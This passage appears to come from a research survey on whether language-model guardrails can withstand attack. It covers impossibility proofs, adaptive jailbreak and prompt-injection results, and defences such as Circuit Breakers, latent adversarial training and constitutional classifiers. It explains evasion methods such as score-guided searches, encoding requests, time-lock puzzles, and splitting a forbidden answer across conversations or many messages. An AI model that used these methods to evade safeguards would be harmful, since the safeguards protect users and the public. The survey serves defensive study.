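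The team mostly tested each defence on its own, so it remains unclear how well several would work together. When they combined filters, attacks still got through. They nevertheless consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a larger defence.

### How much the attacker had to work with

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power, and they gave the search attack each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. They were testing whether each defence worked at all, not how much effort it would take to break. Security researchers usually make similar assumptions.

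A provider can't infer from the 90% figures how often attacks on its product will succeed, because real attackers often have less access than the attackers in those tests. They may see only the assistant's replies, pay for every query and lose their accounts when the provider notices them. Without the score, the search would often have had little to guide it.

The objection is weaker when it comes to computing power, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which many attackers could run. It is also weaker for some of the filters. Of the four, only Model Armor is proprietary, and an attacker can run a private copy of any of the other three filters and read its scores.

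Against MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without being told how the defence worked and in 95% with a full description, which gives a rough idea of how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. Secrecy helped the defence, but most attacks succeeded despite it. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure if breaking it takes more computation than anyone has, but not if a cluster of ordinary processors could break it in a day.

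### A proof about finite sets of rules

Breaking existing defences can't prove that the next one will fail, so some researchers have looked for proofs. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the best-known one in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, it shows that every finite set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt.

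Vassilev (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem in the manuscript version of *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev treats a guardrail as a checker that looks for a proof that a prompt breaks the policy. He assumes there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.

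Only finitely many programs have at most *n* characters, and each outputs at most one prompt, so there are forbidden prompts that no program that short can output. Suppose the checker could prove this about one of them. A short program could then search through every prompt and every possible proof, and output the first prompt that had such a proof. This is a contradiction, because no short program can output that prompt. The checker can therefore never prove this about any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

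The manuscript needs a further argument to show that any prompt gets past the guardrail. The statement the checker cannot prove is about how long a program must be, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a guardrail can block a prompt without proving anything about program length. For example, the theorem applies to the checker of a filter that rejects every prompt, yet no attack on that filter succeeds.

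Vassilev also defends his conclusion less formally, arguing that language offers endless ways to hide a harmful request while any set of rules is finite. This argument is plausible and fits the record of broken defences, but it isn't a proof.

### Limits on filtering by meaning

Other proofs directly address whether a filter can sort harmful text from harmless text. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with models that write software. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it produces a given kind of behaviour. A filter would have to do this to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one.

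*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a guardrail between an AI agent and the computer it operates. It adds that no finite blocklist can catch every dangerous program, because infinitely many programs can produce the same behavior.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, work out which policies a filter can enforce perfectly. They assume that the model can produce any finite text. A filter that blocks all forbidden texts and allows all others then exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on a list of phrases, but not for a ban on programs that would cause harm. Any filter that blocks every harmful program must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

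A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still fail rarely. If it misjudges one text in a billion at every length, most users would never see a mistake. Amer and colleagues stress that their results set no minimum for the average error rate. They also note that exact filtering is possible in some cases where outputs have a maximum length. In principle, a developer could list every possible output with the right verdict, although the list would be far too long to write.

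Glukhov and colleagues have another argument that does cover texts of limited length. A harmful text is just as harmful in encoded form if the user can decode it. Suppose the cooking assistant may share salad recipes but not dessert recipes, and the user has given it a code in which a certain salad recipe stands for chocolate cake. A filter that checks only the output cannot determine which meaning the user will take from it. Any permitted text could be the encoded form of a forbidden one, so a filter that had to rule out every hidden meaning would have to block everything.

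This argument depends on the model being able to apply any code the user describes and on the filter having no access to that code. It does not cover filters that read the request as well as the answer. The method is also less useful to attackers than it seems, because a user who had to write out the cake recipe to define the code would already have the recipe. A practical code has to work on text the user has never seen, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models do not always follow such instructions correctly.

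Their last argument is that a user can assemble a forbidden answer from permitted ones. The cooking assistant might explain in separate conversations how to bake a sponge, melt chocolate and make icing, and a filter that examines one answer at a time would block none of them. The user still has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Someone who lacks the expertise to make something dangerous may lack that knowledge too, so the threat varies from case to case.

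### Requests that a weaker filter cannot read

Even where a correct filter exists, running it may take too much computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that run faster than the model they protect. The premise is realistic because a provider would rarely want to double its costs by checking each request with a second model of the same size.

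Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. If a harmful request is locked inside the puzzle, a model with enough time can solve it and read the request, but a filter with much less time cannot tell that the request is there.

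The theorem depends on the standard assumption that such puzzles are secure. More importantly, it shows only that a model with this weakness exists. Ball and colleagues built that model for the proof and admit that its behaviour is contrived. Another version defeats much more powerful filters, but it requires the model to share a secret key with the attacker. The result rules out a filtering method that works for every possible model, but a particular model could still have a good filter.

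They reply that attackers have exploited seemingly contrived weaknesses before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from users of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by exploiting a flaw that many had considered only theoretical.

Checking the model's answers does not avoid the problem. Ball and colleagues prove that for any model, there is a second model that runs about as fast and gives answers that are harmful under some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell those answers from the first model's. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. They again constructed the standard of harm for the proof. The theorem does not apply to the many real cases in which harm is easier to recognise.

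They conclude that developers cannot make a model safe by surrounding it with filters and must build good judgement into the model itself. This supports only part of the view that no guardrail can hold, because it counts against relying on external filters but gives a reason to invest in training.

### Why rare behaviours can come back

Training has its own theoretical limit. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask what happens when training makes a behaviour rare but does not remove it. They describe the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. If α is the share of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt, the odds that the model behaves like the bad part after a prompt *x* are:

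odds = α/(1 − α) × *P*₋(*x*)/*P*₊(*x*)

Here *P*₋(*x*) is the probability that the bad part would produce the prompt, and *P*₊(*x*) is the same probability for the good part. The prompt is evidence about which kind of text the model is continuing. If the prompt is much more typical of the bad part than of the good part, the model continues in the bad part's style.

Suppose the bad part makes up one millionth of the mixture and each prompt token doubles its odds. After 20 tokens, its odds have grown by a factor of 2^20, or 1,048,576, so the two parts are about equally likely. The table compares this with a model in which training has made the bad part a thousand times rarer.

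| Length of prompt | Chance of bad behaviour if α is one in a million | Chance if α is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
| 10 tokens | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 20 tokens | 51% | 0.1% |
| 30 tokens | 99.9% | 52% |

The extra training only forces the attacker to write about ten more tokens. The required length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so even a very large reduction in α adds little. Wolf and colleagues measure length in sentences, and prove that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

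(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/β

The number β measures how strongly each sentence separates the two parts, and ε is a small margin by which the model may still behave better than the bad part. Common precautions add limited protection. If the service generates 1,000 answers and keeps the best behaved, the attacker in the example needs about ten more tokens. A system instruction helps more, because the extra length the attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. The model's own refusals also help, since they are evidence for the good part.

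Wolf and colleagues conjecture that some training could be counterproductive. In their experiments on Meta's Llama 2 13B, β was about five times higher for the version trained with human feedback. For example, if the bad part was originally one in a thousand and each token doubled its odds, ten tokens would make the odds about even. If training made the bad part one in a million but also raised β fivefold, each token would multiply the odds by 32, and four tokens would be enough.

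The theorem assumes that every further sentence keeps separating the two parts. If the first token doubled the odds of the bad part, and each later token had half the effect of the one before on the log-odds, a prompt of any length could raise the odds at most fourfold. A bad part that began at one in a million would never exceed about four in a million. The theorem also does not apply to a behaviour the model cannot produce at all, or to a filter outside the model.

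The experiments give the idea some support. Prompts of about three sentences were enough to shift the behaviour of Llama 2 13B, roughly as the theory predicted. However, the experiments tested attitudes, such as being disagreeable or hostile to immigration. They did not test whether prompts could get the model to give accurate instructions for something dangerous, which takes knowledge as well as a change of attitude.

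### Whether an attacker can find a breaking input

A proof that a breaking input exists does not show that anyone can find it. If a model recognises 100,000 different tokens, there are 10^100 possible inputs of 20 tokens. If only one of them works, an attacker has almost no chance of guessing it. If one in a million works, random guessing will find one after about a million tries on average. The proof would hold in both cases.

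A good password keeps attackers out, even though the right input would open the account, because guessing it takes too long. Attackers can often tell from a chat assistant's partial answers how close an attempt came, which they can't do with a login page. None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested made finding a successful attack anywhere near as hard as guessing a good password.

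The results based on Rice's theorem show that no filter for harmful programs can be perfect, but the filter's mistakes might all involve programs that nobody would want. An attacker who wants a specific behaviour needs the filter to fail on a text that provides it. Wolf's theorem is more relevant to a targeted attack because it applies to whichever behaviour the attacker chooses, provided the model meets the theorem's assumptions.

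Wolf and colleagues also come closest to showing how to find the input, because their proof constructs the prompt by sampling text from the bad part of the model. They acknowledge that nobody can separate that part from the rest in practice, so they used a copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly. An attacker who can make such a copy can usually get the bad behaviour from it directly, without attacking the original. The method would be more useful if text from a weak model also worked on a stronger one, but these experiments did not test that.

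Vassilev notes that his proof does not show attackers how to construct an attack. He recommends continuously testing and updating guardrails. Help Net Security quotes him as aiming for a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". That goal is compatible with the weak form of the view but not the strong one, because it assumes that defenders can make finding exploits take more resources than attackers have.

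The case for the strong form of this view therefore rests mainly on past results, in which skilled attackers found inputs that broke most of the defences they examined, usually with modest resources. Those results leave open whether a defence would hold if it forced every attacker to use far more resources.

### Certified defences

Some defences come with a proof that no attack of a certain kind can succeed. For an image classifier, the guarantee usually has this form:

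for every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, the classifier gives *x* + δ the same label as *x*

Here *x* is the original picture, ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest change the guarantee covers. Unlike a test, the proof rules out every attack within the limit, including methods nobody has invented yet. A certified defence therefore disproves the claim that all defences must fail, as long as the attacker stays within the limit.

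Attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the changes that a certified defence covers. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes Shadow Attack, a method that Ghiasi and colleagues used to break certified defences. If a defence's guarantee is mathematically correct, an attack can succeed only by making a change the guarantee does not cover. Such a change may be large by the measure the proof uses and still go unnoticed by a person.

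A useful limit is much harder to choose for text. Suppose a developer could prove that a filter's verdict on a 20-word request stays the same when someone replaces up to two words, each with any of 1,000 alternatives. The guarantee would cover about 190 million variations, but an attacker could escape it by writing a new sentence with the same meaning. Covering every such sentence would require a precise definition of meaning, which brings back the problem of deciding what counts as harmful.

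According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, no current defence for systems that handle both images and text offers provable guarantees and practical robustness while also working on large models.

Developers can get firmer guarantees by restricting what the system does. Glukhov and colleagues describe a service that accepts only approved requests and returns only approved answers. In principle the provider could check every combination, but the service would be little more than a large lookup table.

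Amer and colleagues suggest checking actions instead of text. If a monitor observes everything a program is about to do and can stop each action, it can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions. For example, a rule that an assistant may email only the user's saved contacts can hold no matter how an attacker words a hidden instruction. The rule would not stop the assistant from sending one of those contacts something harmful.

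## The view that models can be trained to resist unforeseen attacks

Researchers have broken many defences that worked by recognising or deflecting attacks. Some researchers think developers should instead suppress the harmful behaviour inside the model. A user can ask for a chocolate cake recipe in countless ways, but every successful attempt ends with the model writing the recipe. If the model cannot write it, the wording of the request should not matter.

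Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that developers who take this approach need to cover only a well-defined set of harmful outputs, not every input that might lead to one. They also say language models have an advantage over image classifiers, which pick a label in one step. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so an attacker has to steer the whole process and the defence has many chances to interrupt it.

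The approach could protect against unforeseen attack methods, but developers still have to anticipate which outputs are harmful. Zou and colleagues limit their claim to content that a model should never produce, which excludes many prompt injections.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks against itself, came to language models from image classifiers. The aim is to find the weights that achieve:

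min over *θ* of E[max over *x*′ in *A*(*x*) of *L*(*θ*, *x*′, *y*)]

*θ* stands for the model's weights, *x* for a request and *y* for the response the developer wants. *A*(*x*) is the set of altered versions of *x* that the attacker may use. The loss *L* is high when the model is unlikely to give *y*, and E is the average over the training requests.

In each round of training, the attacker searches *A*(*x*) for the version of the request with the highest loss, while the weights stay fixed. The developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that version. If the search always found the worst version, a low final loss would mean that the model resists everything in *A*(*x*). In practice the search can miss it, and the formula gives no guarantee for inputs outside the set.

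Suppose *A*(*x*) contains a request for a dessert recipe followed by any string of 20 tokens. The search finds a string that gets the recipe 60% of the time, and training cuts this to 1%. Another string works 90% of the time, but the search never finds it, so training may leave it as effective as before. A request in different words lies outside *A*(*x*), so training never tests it.

Zou and colleagues saw this pattern in R2D2, a version of Mistral 7B trained against the 2023 gradient attack. That attack succeeded on 8% of harmful requests to R2D2, compared with 89% for an ordinary Mistral model. Two attacks that use a language model to write the prompts succeeded on 60% and 69% of requests to R2D2, compared with 70% and 86% for the ordinary model. R2D2 also scored lower on a test of following instructions, with 6.0 out of 10 compared with 7.6. The comparison is rough because the two models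 also differed in the rest of their training.

### Disturbing the model's internal values

In March 2024, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed a way to prepare for attacks without having examples of them. A model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Latent adversarial training disturbs these numbers and leaves the text alone:

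min over *θ* of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*)]

The function *f* is the part of the model before the disturbance δ, and *g* is the part after it. The bound ε limits the size of δ. In each round, the attacker looks for the disturbance that does most to prevent the wanted response, and the developer then trains the model to give that response anyway. The search is easier than a search over text because activations, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts.

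The method might help models resist unforeseen attacks because many different prompts could have similar effects inside the model. For example, several wordings might all lead the model to treat a harmful request as innocent. If the model learns to behave well despite that internal change, it should resist all of those wordings, including ones nobody has tried. Casper and colleagues tested the idea on kinds of attack they had kept out of training, and on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. They considered the results promising.

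A targeted version followed in July 2024. In the original version, the attacker only tries to push the model away from the wanted response. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) has the attacker push the model towards a particular harmful response as well. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes the quantity that the attacker raises and the developer lowers as:

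*L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*) − *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *z*)

Here *y* is the harmless response and *z* the harmful one. If the loss is the negative logarithm of a response's probability, this difference is the logarithm of the harmful response's probability divided by the harmless one's. Suppose a cooking assistant has a 90% probability of refusing a dessert request and a 1% probability of giving one particular recipe. The difference is log(0.01/0.9), or about −4.5. A disturbance that changes the probabilities to 20% and 50% raises the difference to about 0.9, and training then adjusts the model to reduce it under the same disturbance.

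Latent training still protects only against disturbances to the activations up to size ε, so a prompt that changes them by more could succeed. The targeted version also depends on the developer's examples of harmful responses. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) criticises these as too narrow, since real jailbreaks can also produce harmful role-play, hypothetical scenarios or computer code. It proposes training without fixed harmful responses.

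### Circuit Breakers

Zou and colleagues published Circuit Breakers in June 2024. The method changes what happens inside the model when it starts to produce something harmful, instead of training the model to withstand disturbances.

The developer prepares two sets of text. One contains harmful answers, often without the requests that led to them, so that the model learns to react to the answer and not to a particular way of asking. The other contains ordinary conversations and proper refusals, which the model should handle as before. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy with two losses:

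*L*ₛ = max(0, cos(*h*₀(*s*), *h*(*s*)))

*L*ᵣ = ‖*h*₀(*r*) − *h*(*r*)‖

For a harmful text *s* or an ordinary text *r*, *h*₀ gives the original model's activations and *h* gives the new model's. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lowering the first loss moves the new model's activations on harmful text to a direction unrelated to the original one. The second loss keeps activations on ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and gradually shifts weight to the second until both count equally.

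If an attacker gets such a model to begin a harmful answer, the activations that would normally produce the rest of the answer are no longer there. The model may then refuse or produce incoherent text. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) shows a model with circuit breakers refusing one harmful request normally and responding to another with a string of disconnected words.

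In the original tests, the average success rate across a range of attacks fell from 77% to 10% on Mistral 7B and from 38% to 4% on Llama 3 8B. Scores for following instructions barely changed. The method also cut compliance by 84% when the attacker could adjust the pixels of an image accompanying a harmful request, even though image classifiers remain vulnerable to this kind of attack.

Zou and colleagues did not train the models on any of these attacks, though they chose some of the method's settings using a fixed set of attacks from the same benchmark. The method also made the models more cautious, and the share of ordinary requests that Llama 3 refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) still describes the method as strong against many attacks but prone to refusing harmless requests.

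The protection extended less well to new kinds of harm. Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Every model resisted attacks best in the category it was trained on, and its resistance in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to that one. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, protected against other harms better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

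Later attacks succeeded much more often than those in the original tests. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reached a 100% success rate by directly optimising the numbers that represent the input. Nasr and colleagues also reached 100% with their own adaptive attack.

### People who attack over several messages

Also in 2024, Li, Han and colleagues tested whether these defences would hold up in an ordinary conversation (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). They hired experienced red teamers, people who look for weaknesses in AI systems, to attack four defended models through a chat window. Up to three red teamers worked separately on each of 240 harmful behaviours, and each had 30 minutes. The researchers also ran six automated single-message attacks.

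Two of the defences were Circuit Breakers and targeted latent adversarial training. DeRTa trains a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. Cygnet is a closed model that combines circuit breakers with related methods. The table shows the share of behaviours on which at least one attack succeeded.

| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | Human red teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
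| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% (from its developers' tests) | 70.4% |

No single automated attack succeeded on more than 6% of behaviours against either of the first two defences, which made them look almost secure. People succeeded on more than 70%, without seeing the models' weights or output probabilities. Their successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

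Over 90% of the successful attacks needed more than one message. Zou and colleagues had tested circuit breakers only on single exchanges, so the training may not have covered conversations. A conversation also lets an attacker approach a harmful answer through steps that each look harmless, which is a problem for any method that acts only on a recognisably harmful state. Glukhov and colleagues similarly argue that a user can assemble a forbidden answer from permitted parts.

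The gap between people and programs reflects more than the effect of conversation. People could also adjust how random the model's answers were, and they had a time limit, whereas the programs had limits on computation. Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly, especially for Cygnet. They also did not test people against an undefended model, so the results do not show how much the defences slowed people down. Circuit Breakers still resisted attack on nearly half of the behaviours.

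### Treating a disguised request like a plain one

More recent work has tested training methods against attackers that learn from the finished defence. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (May 2026), Shah, Brinkmann and Angell studied five models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A model often refuses a plain harmful request but complies when the user disguises it. Activation Consistency Training teaches the model to treat both versions the same way.

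For each pair of requests, the method runs the plain version through the original model and records the activations just before the answer begins. It then runs the disguised version through the model in training and adjusts the weights to make its activations match:

*L* = E[Σ‖*h*(disguised) − *h*₀(plain)‖²]

The sum covers every layer and about six tokens. These tokens mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn, so they are the same in both versions. A second term keeps the activations for ordinary requests close to their original values. For prompt injections, the plain version is a task without the hidden instruction, and the model learns to ignore the instruction.

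Unlike Circuit Breakers, this method does not need the developer to choose where harmful activations should go, but it relies on the original model's response to the plain request. If the model would answer a dangerous question asked openly, making it treat a disguised version the same way would not help.

Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each finished model. The jailbreak attacker had 40 attempts at each behaviour, and the prompt injection attacker had eight at each task. The table gives the share of behaviours or tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. The last column shows how the models trained to resist jailbreaks scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

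| Model | Jailbreaks, before and after | Prompt injections, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% → 1% | 100% → 37% | 83.1% → 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 0% | 96% → 59% | 80.3% → 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% → 14% | 100% → 63% | 60.9% → 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% → 33% | 100% → at least 96% | 69.6% → 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% → 0% | 91% → 50% | 75.9% → 70.1% |

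The jailbreak results are some of the best evidence for this view, because the attackers could adapt and the test behaviours were not in the training data. The results for prompt injection are much weaker. After training, attacks from fixed lists succeeded against Gemma less than 4% of the time on average, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on almost every task. Shah and colleagues also trained separate versions of each model for jailbreaks and prompt injections, so they did not show that one model can resist both.

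Supervising activations generally worked better than training the model to write the same answer to both versions. When Qwen3-8B was trained on answers, the jailbreak attacker still succeeded on 30% of behaviours. Irpan and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that training on answers worked slightly better in models that do not reason at length.

A further experiment suggests why the results differ. Shah and colleagues replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning that led towards a harmful answer. Models trained on activations still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of those trained on answers tended to comply. Training on activations seems to determine the refusal before the reasoning begins, so corrupted reasoning rarely undoes it.

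The models lost between 3 and 8 points on MMLU, which a provider would notice in a general assistant. MMLU does not measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. The jailbreak attacker started from examples in the same style as the jailbreaks used in training, so the test gives little evidence about unfamiliar styles. Shah and colleagues did not test attackers with access to gradients, but they made some defended models comply again by reversing a simple shift in the activations. This suggests that the defence offers less protection once the weights are public.

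### A guard that learns from its attackers

A defender can also keep training as the attacks change. In *EvoDefense*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) train a guard model placed between the user and the assistant. The guard is separate from the assistant, but it is also meant to resist attacks that were not in the training data.

A small classifier first labels each request as safe or unsafe. If the request is unsafe, the guard writes a replacement prompt that summarises it, lists its risks and states what the assistant may answer. Another model scores the assistant's response for safety. If the score is too low, the guard can use feedback on the failure to revise the prompt. Training alternates between improving an attack program and improving the guard, which learns to prefer the replacement prompts that led to safer responses.

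Li, Hou and colleagues trained the guard using two kinds of attack on one model, then tested it with five kinds of attack on seven models. They first reused attacks that had worked on the undefended assistants. On Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the success rates of three attacks fell from about 30% to between 6% and 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already hard to attack, with success rates of 4% or less, and the guard made little difference.

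They then let an attack program adapt to the complete defended system for up to 20 rounds, using four small open models from 2023 and 2024. The guard no longer learned during this test. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded. The helpfulness score is how often a judge preferred the responses to harmless requests over those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Attack success, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
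|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 30.5% → 6.3% | 79.8% → 78.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.3% → 7.5% | 80.7% → 78.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.4% → 5.6% | 72.2% → 71.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.3% → 11.3% | 92.6% → 91.1% |

Helpfulness fell only slightly, but the adaptive attack was one of the two kinds used to train the guard. The figures therefore don't show whether the guard would resist an adaptive attack of a kind it wasn't trained on. Twenty rounds is also a modest limit for an attacker who wants one particular answer.

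The classifier at first missed between 9% and 19% of requests from two kinds of attack that it had not seen. After Li, Hou and colleagues added one of them to the training data, it missed less than 2% of requests from either. Training on one attack therefore also helped against a similar one, which is better than repairing weaknesses one at a time. However, the classifier was not ready for either attack until it had trained on one of them.

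### Removing dangerous knowledge

Training a model to withhold an answer leaves the knowledge in place, whereas unlearning tries to remove it. RMU, one such method, pushes the activations on hazardous topics towards a random direction, much as Circuit Breakers moves them away from their original direction.

Li, Han and colleagues tested RMU with 43 questions about biology that someone could misuse. Six automated attacks together recovered answers to 26% of them, while human red teamers recovered 51% through conversation, after a total of 240 hours. The red teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity, so they probably did not supply the answers themselves, and much of the knowledge must still have been in the model. Even so, jailbreaking RMU was slower than the other jailbreaks and succeeded less often.

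Developers can also filter dangerous documents out of the pre-training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, presents this as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into models with published weights. The reasoning is that an attacker can't bring back knowledge the model never had. For the same reason, the theorem by Wolf and colleagues about reviving rare behaviours would not apply.

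Filtering training data also has limits. An attacker who has the model's weights and the missing documents could train the model on those documents, and an assistant that can search the web might find them itself. The model might also work out some of the missing information from the documents that remain. Filtering suits specialised knowledge that few other tasks need better than it suits cyberattacks, because the programming knowledge that cyberattacks require also makes a model useful for writing and repairing software.

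### What a fair test of generality would withhold

A defence can resist new attack methods but fail on new kinds of harm, or the reverse. A fair test would therefore withhold from training both whole families of attack, such as all attacks spread over several messages, and whole categories of harmful behaviour, such as all requests about fraud. Splitting a single list of behaviours at random is a weaker test, because the training data may still contain behaviours similar to those in the test.

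Some studies have done part of this. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) tests a defence that adjusts selected components of a model. After training only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, the model rejected 96% of attacks on average, about the same as when the training also included two kinds of jailbreak. It wrongly refused about 10% of harmless requests on a test designed to measure such refusals. This experiment left families of attack out of training, while the category experiment by Zou and colleagues left out kinds of harm and found much more uneven protection.

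Attacks from a fixed list are not a sufficient test of a defence, even if they were kept out of its training. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found that adaptive attacks caused most of the remaining failures in Anthropic's models, while fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Testers should therefore train new attackers against the finished defence, without giving them examples from the defender's training data, and then have people try to break it over several messages.

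The results also depend on how the testers measure success. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that their ranking changed with the measure used. The testers would therefore need to check their judge against human labels. They should also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that resemble the withheld harms.

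Finally, the testers should concentrate some of their effort on a few behaviours. Li, Han and colleagues point out that a malicious user would usually want only a few and could spend far longer than 30 minutes on each, whereas the red teamers they hired had to divide their time among 240.

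## The view that a few dangers can be guarded by dedicated classifiers

Some researchers would reserve the strongest protection for a few severe dangers, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons, and rely on refusal training for everything else.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic first tried to train harmful behaviour out of a model. They report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that training on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. They instead built separate safety classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

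### Why serious misuse may take many answers

Someone without scientific training who wanted to make such a weapon would have to complete many steps. According to Sharma and colleagues, a model would help this person significantly only if it answered the vast majority of their questions in specific detail. The answers would also have to be reliable, because a novice can't tell when one is wrong. A narrow jailbreak would not be enough, so the classifiers aim to prevent universal jailbreaks.

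Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which every step must succeed. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Going by their most successful tester, they assume that the guarded model gives an attacker a full answer for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest. The average chance of success per step is then:

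0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The table shows what these assumptions imply for processes of different lengths.

| Steps | Success with an unguarded model | Success with the guarded model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 77% | 27% | 3 times |
| 20 | 36% | 0.5% | 67 times |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | 36,000 times |

Sharma and colleagues simulated the 50-step case and report a median reduction of about 100,000 times.

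These figures depend heavily on the attacker having only one chance at each step. If the attacker noticed every failure and got one more independent chance at that step, they would complete 50 steps about 7% of the time with the guarded model and 88% with the unguarded one, only a 13-fold reduction. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people could probably recover from some errors by asking again, and they offer the calculation as an illustration, not an estimate. The argument also helps little when a single answer is enough to cause harm, as the first row shows.

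### From written rules to a classifier

Each classifier starts from a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and what to allow. In an example from Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

A language model trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse then writes questions and answers for every category in the rules. The developers use other programs to translate and paraphrase these examples and to rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They add harmless questions from contractors and train the classifiers to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

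The classifiers also need training examples of what to allow. Including examples generated from the list of permitted topics improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because they helped the classifiers distinguish permitted from forbidden content.

The list for one chemical weapons classifier included making counterfeit money and writing computer viruses, because neither is related to chemical weapons. A jailbreak for counterfeiting would not trigger this classifier, so only the model's own refusals could block it.

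The system uses two classifiers. The input classifier reads the request, and it also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the assistant. The output classifier reads the answer as the assistant writes it. After each token *t*, it estimates the probability *p*ₜ that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer as soon as this estimate passes a threshold. Whether an answer gets through therefore depends on the highest estimate so far:

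*m*ₜ = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ)

Training starts by comparing each *p*ₜ with the correct label, because this makes learning stable. It gradually shifts to comparing *m*ₜ with the label, which is closer to how the service uses the classifier. The service can still stop an answer after the user has already read something harmful, which happened in 1.17% of attacks in an automated test.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

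Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults. The 183 active participants looked for a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if an automated judge found that it had at least half as much harmful detail as an unguarded model's answers. Participants knew how the system worked. For most of the programme, they could also learn which answers had counted and try again.

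Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 jailbreaks they submitted unlocked all ten questions, although nine unlocked more than six. When an answer had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no submission unlocked more than five. Some successes were also less useful than they looked, because a long answer could earn points by covering many topics.

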